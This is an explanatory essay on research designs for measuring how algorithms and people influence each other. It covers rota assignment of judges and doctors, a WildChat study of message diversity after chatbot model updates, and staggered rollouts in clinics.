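Many courts and hospitals assign cases by rota, which can approximate random assignment. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite several studies that use such assignment to compare algorithms with judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 people, of whom 9 reoffend, and a lenient judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 16 reoffend. The extra 20 people include 7 who reoffend, so their risk is 35%. If an algorithm had scored their risk at 20%, its score was too low for people the strict judge would have detained, whose outcomes are missing from that judge's record. This calculation works only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

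A rota could also show how people learn from a system. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and each doctor sees 20 outcomes in the first week, about one doctor in eight will see no errors and about one in eight will see four or more, purely by chance. If the doctors who saw four or more still override the system more often a month later than those who saw none, the early errors probably caused the difference.

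Researchers can use this method to study how the system influences people because there are many people to compare. A system that all the doctors share has only one history, so the same method can't show how the doctors influence it. That would require a separate version of the system for each doctor, learning from that doctor alone.

### Chatbot users after an update

Chatbots raise this problem on a large scale because a new version can reach every user of a service on the same day. Qiu and colleagues used WildChat to test their theory that people and chatbots reinforce each other's opinions. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users, collected over a year from a website that gave access to OpenAI's models.

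They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with broad topics near the trunk and specific ones at the tips. Two football clubs would share a small branch, while a football club and a tax law would connect only near the trunk. They scored the diversity of a set of messages by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree, from 0 if all the concepts are identical to 1 if they are all unrelated. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

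The researchers then looked for a bend in the trend on the day the website switched to a new version of a model. This method, called a regression kink design, helps isolate the effect of the switch because most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, don't bend the trend on one particular day. Diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed, though they gave mixed results for the second GPT-3.5 switch.

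New kinds of users might still have arrived with the new versions, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages over time. Messages became less diverse after version switches on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). Over the whole year, users' messages about values became less diverse with GPT-4 but more diverse with GPT-3.5.

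Several other explanations are possible. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large difference in messages about values. Publicity is a less likely cause, because rival companies' launches fell on other dates and the website usually switched versions some time after OpenAI's own release. A simpler possibility is that the new version answered differently. If it gave blander replies to political questions, people might have stopped asking them, even if the model had learned nothing from its users.

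At most, the data show the model's influence on its users. They don't show the users' influence on the model, because the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI trained on and had to assume that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. Messages can also become less varied without becoming less accurate. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

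A staggered update would give a stronger test. Suppose a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics gets a new version of a diagnostic system in March and the rest get it in June. Between February and April, the override rate falls from 30% to 20% in the first group and from 30% to 26% in the second group, which still has the old version. The update then accounts for about 6 points of the first group's 10-point drop, and the second group should show a similar drop after June.

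The developers could study the other direction by training the March version on decisions from only some of the clinics, again chosen at random. If the new version moved closer to those doctors' first judgements on fresh cases than to other doctors', it would have learned something particular to them, and the developers could use the outcomes to check whether it was true. The main obstacle is that half of the clinics have to keep the old version for three months, which is hard to justify if the new one is clearly safer.
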